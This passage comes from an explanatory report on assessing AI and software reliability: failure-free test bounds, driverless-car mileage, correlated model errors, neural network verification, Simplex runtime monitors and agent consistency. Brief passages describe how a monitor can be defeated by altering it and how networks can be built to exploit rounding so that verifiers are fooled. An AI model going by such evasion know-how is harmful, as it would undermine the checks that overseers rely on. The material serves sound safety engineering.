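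Littlewood adds evidence that debugging has diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving the rare ones. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use.

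A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the record from before the repair can't show how bad that fault could be. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat a safety-critical program as new after every repair and count only the failure-free time since then. The case for this is at least as strong after a model is retrained, since retraining can change all the weights at once.

Even a long record on an unchanged system supports only a modest prediction. According to Littlewood, he and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. One way to get this result is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. After t₀ failure-free hours, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving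 a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that distribution:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

Without prior reason to expect a low failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failure has a one-half chance of running that long again without failure. For a 90% chance of another year without failure, the operator needs a nine-year failure-free record. An engineer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could start from a different prior distribution and get a higher probability from the same record.

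### What the calculation assumes

The bound applies only if use during the test matches use afterwards. A thousand failure-free years on three-metre tanks would support no claim about the pump controller on a five-metre tank. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the past mix, not just similar. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. One unusual combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination is absent from the old records but occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software will fail there repeatedly, even though almost every other input is the same.

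Engineers may not know which conditions affect a system's reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that its developer had designed not to depend on satellite positioning. When assessors jammed the satellite signals, the software soon stopped working properly. In a fleet, operating hours also accumulate faster than the variety of conditions they cover. A thousand pump controllers that run through the same dry week accumulate 168,000 hours, none of them during a storm.

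The operator also has to recognise every failure. If monitoring catches only a fraction d of them, a clean record bounds only the rate of failures that monitoring would catch, and the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(dt). Missing half the failures doubles the bound. A plausible wrong answer from an AI system may go unrecorded, and the operator may not know d.

Failures are difficult to recognise even with full logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the monitor brakes the car and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done before they can tell a good decision from a false alarm. Some records show only that the monitor failed, without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Salako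 and Muhammad show that an assessor who uses such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with assumptions chosen to be cautious.

Finally, the system must not change during the test or afterwards. This rules out updates, as well as many systems that carry information from one task to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood accept software that returns to a known starting state after each task, as many nuclear protection systems do. An AI agent that keeps notes on earlier work, or searches a growing collection of documents, may no longer be the same system six months after its operator tested it.

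### Adding prior evidence: the case of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the bound to driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a fatality. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculates that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release. A fleet of 10,000 cars could supply the evidence quickly, but the public would be sharing the road with those cars while the company collected it.

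Zhao and colleagues reply that a company usually knows something about its car before a road test. It may have simulation results, or a separate safety system that engineers have verified. Ordinary Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify all these probabilities, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on them. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. It then uses the distribution that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief.

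When there are no fatalities, the least favourable distribution has only two possible rates. Either the car just meets its engineering goal, ε, or it is just worse than the limit that the company wants to claim, p. If θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the number of fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the claim is about

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

With ε 100 times lower than the human rate and θ at 90%, the company needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 10%, it needs 476 million. The two methods roughly agree when θ is 50%, and when θ reaches 95% the formula requires no driving. Much of the disagreement about how many miles a company should drive is therefore about how confident to be before testing starts.

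That belief is hardest to justify for the learned parts of the car. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it largely on simpler safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which may not need machine learning. Careful development is weaker support for it. Littlewood points out that surprisingly little data exists on how reliable the products of any particular development process are, and that even good data would give only their average reliability.

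### One fatality without an explanation

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that kills someone after a clean record, when no evidence points to a design fault. The company blames bad luck and asks to keep testing the same car. Their figures give an estimate of how much not knowing the cause hinders the company.

Suppose the company wants to claim at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, again with 90% prior confidence that the car meets the engineering goal. The formula requires about 186 million miles without a fatality. If there is one, Zhao and colleagues put the total at 3.88 billion, about 21 times as many. The increase is so large because they allow for the possibility that a car that meets the goal causes as little as one fatality in 10^15 miles, which makes a single death strong evidence that this car missed the goal.

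If investigators had found the fault and engineers had repaired it, the company could assess the repaired car as a new one. With the same 90% confidence in that car, the company would need another 186 million miles instead of 3.7 billion. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the repair, because 90% confidence in the next version may be too high after a fatal fault. The comparison also depends on the assumed best possible fatality rate. But even if that rate were 1,000 times higher, at one fatality in 10^12 miles, the company would need about 2.2 billion miles after an unexplained fatality.

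An update can also make much of the earlier evidence unusable. Suppose a company has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to claim that its car is as safe as a human driver, and then releases a new version. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more driving. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and if it is 80% confident, 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the company has no separate evidence that the new version meets the engineering goal, only the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

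Conservative inference can also allow for doubts about the statistical model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that test outcomes are independent, and finds that confidence in a driverless car can still approach 100% in some cases despite recorded failures. These methods all still require exposure, and none supports a claim that goes beyond both the test and the prior evidence. In the example above, no amount of fatality-free driving could show that the car was better than its engineering goal.

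### Targets that testing can reach

Many systems have less demanding requirements than aircraft. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has software that shuts down the reactor when conditions become dangerous. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. According to Littlewood, experts agreed during licensing that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands, partly because the tests did not represent real demands. A review of the plant's other protections found that this lower reliability was enough. Engineers later ran a statistical test of the size needed to demonstrate the original figure.

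Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that computers have made such tests much more practical. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a million demands takes about 4.6 million tests. Ashmore's team at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built an automated tester for a control program already in service, which ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would finish 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes. Within a day, it could test all of the roughly 134 million inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals, which would remove the need for a statistical argument about untested inputs.

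These tests need an automatic way to recognise a wrong answer. Ashmore's team used a formal specification, a precise mathematical description of what the program should do. Machine learning tasks usually lack one. Ashmore also considers millions of hours of testing barely plausible for software that runs continuously. The approach is better suited to a small program that decides when to shut a valve than to a language model that accepts almost any text.

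Even a rough estimate of a program's failure rate can change what engineers choose to improve. Ashmore describes a system that fails if a certain part breaks, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The part fails once in 100,000 times and the backup once in 100. Some engineers enter an absurdly small probability for the program, such as 10^−31, so the part looks like the only weakness. But if the program actually fails once in 100 times, both it and its backup fail once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as the part. This calculation assumes that the program and its backup fail independently.

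### When two channels fail together

Suppose a water utility fits a tank with two shut-off channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If p is the probability that one channel fails and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the general formula is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of only 0.1, both channels fail about once in 10,000 demands (a probability of 0.0001). Adding the second channel still makes the tank ten times safer, but the pair fails 100 times as often as the utility would calculate by assuming independence.

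In software, engineers have tried to get independent failures through N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and acts on the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 170 of the million inputs. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

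Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. Littlewood adds that the experiments found some benefit from using several versions. It is hard to know how large the benefit is for a particular system.

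Some of the shared failures came from programmers making similar mistakes. But Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that versions can fail together even if their programmers work independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two independently written versions both fail with probability

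E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99% of a tank's demands are routine and no version fails on them, but 1% come during storms, when each version has a one-in-ten chance of failing. Each version then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Two versions fail together on one storm demand in 100, or one demand in 10,000 overall. A correlation of 0.1 would give almost exactly the same rate, although neither programmer copied from the other.

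Engineers could avoid assuming independence if they could measure how often versions fail together, but joint failures, like the failures of a single reliable system, can be too rare to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together around once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures. In another example, three versions vote once a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at any given vote. If failures are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

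### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Two copies of an AI model have the same weights, so an operator who wants a second opinion may use another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors overlap substantially. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Shared developers and designs accounted for some of the overlap, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

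Mistakes in the test's answer key could explain part of this, because two models that both give the correct answer would be marked wrong and counted as agreeing. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they have the fewest real errors. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both were wrong.

To judge a checking arrangement that uses two models, an operator needs to know how often both are wrong on the same question and how often their wrong answers match. Suppose each model answers 10% of questions wrongly, and the operator accepts any answer on which they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the operator accepts a wrong answer on about 0.3% of all questions. If instead both are wrong on 4% of questions and their wrong answers match 60%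 of the time, the operator accepts a wrong answer on 2.4% of questions, about seven times as many. A disagreement would have warned the operator of an error, but when both models give the same wrong answer, the operator has no reason to look for a cause.

A second model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a checker, because it may miss the same mistakes the first model makes. An operator would learn more by collecting the first model's real mistakes and counting how many the second model catches. A check that uses different information is less likely to share those mistakes. A flow meter in the pipe can show that a pumping schedule has gone wrong even if every available language model would have approved it.

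Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but that language models have made programs much cheaper, and people have started generating many versions from one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to these programs too. If one model writes them all, they may fail together because of the model's mistakes as well as the difficulty of the task.

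### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood describes a form of redundancy that avoids assuming independent failures. A complex main system has a much simpler backup, as at Sizewell B, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the backup is hard-wired. Engineers could never believe that the main system was free of design faults, but they might reasonably give the backup a 99% chance of having none. Littlewood then assumes the worst about the remaining 1%: if the backup has a design fault, it fails every time the main system does. The probability that both fail is

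P(main system fails) × P(backup has a design fault).

If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, the pair fails once in a million demands. This still assumes that the main system is no more likely to fail when the backup has a design fault. Littlewood considers that much more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail on different inputs.

The argument could apply to an AI system with a conventional backup. Suppose 3,000 failure-free tests support the claim that a learned controller fails to stop the pump at most once in 1,000 times, and engineers are 99% sure that the float switch has no design fault. A design fault should then cause the tank to overflow at most once in every 100,000 times the pump needs to stop. The utility would have to add the chance that the switch has rusted, which the formula leaves out. The argument also requires a task that has a simple backup.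 A float can detect a full tank, but no equally simple device can recognise every leak from the sound of a pipe.

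## Mathematical proofs and runtime safeguards

A float switch makes a good backup because engineers can work through everything it might do. Formal verification aims to provide similar assurance for software by proving that a program behaves as required for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. Researchers have extended it to neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most of today's machine learning. When a proof isn't feasible, an operator can put simpler equipment around the network to limit the harm it does, or attach a statistical margin of error to its output.

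### What a proof about a neural network states

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form of the problem. If f is the function that the network computes and X is a set of inputs, a verifier has to decide whether

for every x in X, f(x) lies in the permitted set.

For a learned pump controller, X might contain every level reading above 4.5 metres, combined with any flow rate and any time of day, and the permitted set might contain only the command "off". The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X that produces a forbidden output. Engineers can replay any counterexample it finds. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of X, which testing individual inputs could not establish. It may also run out of time before doing either.

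Researchers most often study local robustness, which requires a network to give the same answer for all inputs close to a known example. A typical proof shows that a photograph keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Each proof covers only small changes to one photograph, so every new photograph needs its own proof.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A tiny network with two of them computes

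y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose engineers need to prove that y, the sum of two terms, never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that y lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't confirm the limit. The true maximum is 1, because the second term is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the terms as if they could vary independently.

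Splitting the range at x = 0 recovers it. For x between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second is zero, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds for the other half, which proves the property.

Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning it never confirms a false property, but incomplete, meaning it may fail to confirm a true one. Splitting on every ReLU gives a definite answer, but each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

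Better methods bound each ReLU with a straight line, which lets them keep track of how terms depend on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves that the maximum of y is 1 without splitting. The lines are loose in places (at x = 0 the bound is 1 but y is 0), and the slack can build up from layer to layer. The leading verifiers therefore compute linear bounds first and split only where these are too loose.

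The choice of method matters more in deeper networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds with interval arithmetic. The result for a two-layer network barely changed, but the bounds for a six-layer network moved by up to 792, which makes them useless for most purposes. Graphics processors do most of this arithmetic, and their memory limits the size of network that a verifier can handle.

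### From collision avoidance to power grids

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers were considering replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the cases between them untested.

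Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 4.6 days of computing, and the attempts on the remaining four timed out. An 11-hour search for a violation of a third property found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

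ACAS Xu has since become an easy test. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered 13 tools. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often took about two seconds per question. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that include a network's weights.

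| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Questions α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Predictions stay in range or move in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Setting power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of grid limits stay within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
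| Classifying images with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

A property counts as settled if the verifier either proves it or finds a counterexample. In the power-grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties and disproved six. The properties concern the power balance at each point of the grid, line loads, generator output and voltages, so verifiers can already answer questions that matter to a grid operator, at least about small networks.

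Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGG-16. Transformers, the family of networks that includes language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images that a simple verifier could handle, so 123 out of 200 understates what tools can do with an average image.

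Language models are much further from full verification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The bounds cover the first two layers of attention, the step that determines how strongly each word influences the others, but not the text the model finally produces.

A guarantee for every possible text is also hard to prove because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 pieces. A verifier that can only feed inputs to the model and inspect the answers would have to try them all. A practical proof needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as commands that follow a fixed grammar. A utility could restrict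 an AI agent to such commands, but it would lose much of the flexibility that leads people to choose a language model.

### How far to trust a verifier

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. Of the 13 tools at VNN-COMP 2026, eight gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

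A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, 77 more than the winner. The organisers reject a reported proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which an attack could find one. ACT's results may be correct, but the competition had no good way to test them, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

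In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on questions they had constructed so that they knew the answers in advance. They found a programming bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

Numerical tolerances matter because computers round their results. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs on a particular machine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect features of the machine, such as the order in which it adds numbers, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable. The risk is greatest if a supplier is malicious, but rounding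 can also change an ordinary network's output when it is very close to a limit. Proving a stricter limit than required, such as y ≤ 1.4 when the real limit is 1.5, protects against small rounding errors but not against a network designed to exploit rounding.

Verifying the actual code, including its rounding, is harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran seven general software verifiers on 912 programs that implement neural networks or parts of them. Most verdicts were inconclusive and about 3% were wrong. The verifiers reported a safe program as unsafe in 203 of the 213 wrong verdicts, which wastes engineers' time, and an unsafe program as safe in the other ten.

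### What lies outside the proof

Even a flawless proof is only useful if the specification is right. One ACAS Xu property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but engineers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. That specification was too strict, but one that is too loose is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and engineers have no reason to recheck the specification.

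The proof covers only the step from the numbers the network receives to the output it produces. If ice leaves the level sensor stuck at a reading of three metres, a controller proven to switch the pump off above 4.5 metres will keep pumping. The proof also doesn't cover a pump that fails to stop when commanded. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that ACAS Xu gives and left it to future work to show that aircraft following this advice avoid each other. The power-grid benchmark varies electricity demand around a known pattern, and its designers acknowledge that these variations do not exactly match physical laws.

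Retraining changes the weights, which voids the proof. But the utility can rerun the verifier on the new version, perhaps within minutes, whereas a record of failure-free hours has to start again after each update. A proof can also help engineers narrow down the cause of an unexplained failure. If they have proved that the network commands "off" at every high reading and the tank still overflows, they can start by checking the sensor, the pump and the surrounding software.

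### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance protects a system while it runs, whether or not anyone has verified the network. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which shares only its name with the simplex method, the algorithm that Reluplex extends. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, engineers first proposed it as a way to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It works as follows:

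1. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, runs the equipment.
2. A monitor repeatedly checks the state of the equipment against a limit.
3. When the state reaches the limit, the monitor hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified.
4. The simple controller brings the equipment back to safety.

Choosing the limit is the hard part. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes between the safe region, which contains the states that are acceptable now, and a smaller recovery region, which contains the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the system leaves the recovery region.

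For example, suppose a tank overflows at five metres, the pump raises the water by one centimetre a second, and it takes 30 seconds to stop. The water then rises another 30 centimetres after the switch. If the monitor reads the level every ten seconds, it may notice the limit ten centimetres late. The limit can therefore be no higher than

5.00 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 4.60 metres.

If engineers set the monitor's threshold at 4.80 metres, the tank overflows even when the monitor reacts at once and the backup works perfectly, because water at that level is still in the safe region but already outside the recovery region.

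A correct limit can become wrong when the equipment changes. If the utility installs a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, switching to the simple controller at 4.60 metres may let the water reach 5.40, even though the monitor's program is the same. The monitor also fails to protect the tank if it reads the same frozen sensor as the neural network, because one fault disables both. Engineers could set a much lower limit, but then the simple controller would run the tank most of the time and the utility would lose the benefit of the network.

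The reserve controller does not always need its own proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks at run time. The system can always return to the safe path it computed most recently, a general idea described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still have to predict how the aircraft will move, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

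Simplex can contain a failure that nobody can explain, because the monitor checks only the water level, not what caused it. The pump stops at 4.60 metres whether the cause is a gap in the training data, a loose cable or an intruder who has altered the weights. An intruder who can also alter the monitor defeats this safeguard, which is a reason to keep the monitor on separate hardware. After a successful switch, the street is dry and the utility has time to investigate. To decide whether to give control back to the network, the utility still needs to know the cause, or at least have a record of the inputs that led to the switch.

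The design suits equipment with a measurable danger and a safe state within reach. Both conditions are easy to meet for a tank. A car that relies on cameras needs a monitor that can detect when the neural network has missed a pedestrian, which is nearly as hard as detecting the pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception and lets the learned and safety components exchange more information than in earlier designs. In some services the fallback is a person, so the limit has to allow time for that person to understand the situation.

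### Conformal prediction

An operator using a forecast of tomorrow's water demand needs to know how far to trust it, even though the forecast has no dangerous state to monitor. Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any model's output. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method makes no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

Suppose the utility has data from 99 past days that were not used to train the model. It calculates the size of the forecast error on each day, sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 40 cubic metres, the predicted range for tomorrow is the model's forecast plus or minus 40 cubic metres.

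The guarantee assumes that tomorrow is the same kind of day as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. If it takes one of the first 90 places, it falls within the margin, so the range has at least a 90% probability of containing the true demand. For n past cases and a coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the past error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. A bad model also gets 90% coverage, but its range may be too wide to be useful.

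The 90% is an average over possible sets of past days as well as over future days. With a particular set of 99 past days, the long-run coverage usually falls between 83% and 95%. The 90% is also an average over different kinds of day. If 95% of days are ordinary and 5% are frosty, a range that is right on 94% of ordinary days could be right on only 14% of frosty days, when the utility may most need the forecast, and still reach 90% overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes earlier proofs that no method can guarantee the stated coverage separately for every kind of case without further assumptions about the data.

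The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, because tomorrow is no longer like the past days used to set the range. Suppose a drought doubles all the errors. The range of plus or minus 40 now covers only errors that would have been below 20 before. If 60 of the 99 past errors were that small, coverage drops to about 60%, while the software still displays "90%". Some variants of the method can correct for a change in the mix of inputs, but they need an estimate of that change and assume that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same.

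For a range that misses only once in 10,000 cases, the utility would again need a lot of data, at least 9,999 past cases or more than 27 years of daily forecasts. The method is more useful for deciding when to be cautious. If the highest demand in the range exceeds what the reservoir can supply, a person can review the schedule before the pumps follow it.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs from small networks to AI systems in general. It argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as critical infrastructure, and so should meet safety standards at least as strict as the high ones that infrastructure already has to meet. Developers of systems above certain levels of risk or capability would have to supply evidence that their systems meet those standards.

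The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may only be a limit on the probability of harm.

The world model is the most obvious weak point. Engineers can write equations for water in a tank, but nobody has equations for how millions of people will act on a chatbot's advice. A proof based on a poor model could create false confidence. One option is to make the model pessimistic instead of exact. If the utility allowed for rainfall up to twice the heaviest on record, the proof would hold for every storm within that limit. But the controller would keep the tank emptier than necessary, and a worse storm would still be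 outside the proof. For the chatbot, nobody knows what the pessimistic limits should be.

The specification can be similarly hard to write. A requirement such as "the tank must not overflow" is easy to formalise, unlike "the advice must not harm the patient". This is a reason to start with physical infrastructure, where engineers have already expressed many limits as numbers.

Even if an AI model is too large to verify, an operator may be able to verify what it produces. For example, a language model could write a conventional program to control a pump, along with a proof that the program never overfills the tank. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to write formal proofs. The operator would not need to trust the model or know why it wrote the program as it did, because a small proof checker rejects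 any proof that contains a mistake. The operator would still need to check that the proof concerns the right property, and the approach doesn't help with tasks such as recognising a leak by sound, for which nobody can write a conventional program.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, is a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. But the competition doesn't yet require tools to back their verdicts with proofs that a separate program could check, so anyone who relies on Vibecheck's verdicts has to trust software that an AI system wrote. Ladner and colleagues list such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

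## Experiments on how consistently AI agents behave

Nobody can yet prove how an AI agent built on a large language model will behave, so the evidence for its reliability has to come from running it. Agent benchmarks typically run each task once and report the share the agent completes. An operator can't tell from that figure whether a failed task would fail again. Engineers usually begin a diagnosis by reproducing the failure, which is difficult if it occurs at random.

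### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a water utility tests two AI agents on customers' billing requests. The steady agent always completes the same 80% of requests and always fails on the other 20%. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any request, independently on each attempt. The utility can tell the two agents apart by running every request five times.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
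|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Requests completed in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Requests completed in at least one of five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding on all of five runs is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This all-runs measure, known as pass^k for k runs, comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service tasks, and Pan and colleagues also recommend it. Pass@k, which measures whether an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, favours the erratic agent.

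Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency. If there are T tasks and p_t is the success rate on task t, it is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)².

A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome, whether success or failure, and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. The erratic agent's 0.36 is its long-run value. Over only five runs, it would average about 0.49, because five runs often agree by luck. Even an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

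The steady agent is usually easier to manage. The utility can try each kind of request once and send the ones that fail to a person. Engineers can also tell when a repair has worked, because a request that always failed now succeeds. After a useless repair to the erratic agent, the next run would still have an 80% chance of success. Engineers would need to see 14 successes in a row to bring the chance of mistaking a useless repair for a working one below 5%. Most of this agent's failures also disappear on the second try, which leaves the utility with nothing to investigate.

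The erratic agent is the better choice if the utility can check every result automatically and undo the bad ones. Three attempts would raise its success rate to 99.2%, while the steady agent's would stay at 80%. The utility could discard a bad draft letter and have the agent try again, but it could not undo the effects of a valve that the agent had already opened.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

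Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. In the airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer, and a run succeeds if the booking database ends in the right state.

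They ran every task five times under the same conditions. In separate tests they then changed the conditions:

- They had a language model, GPT-4o, write five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
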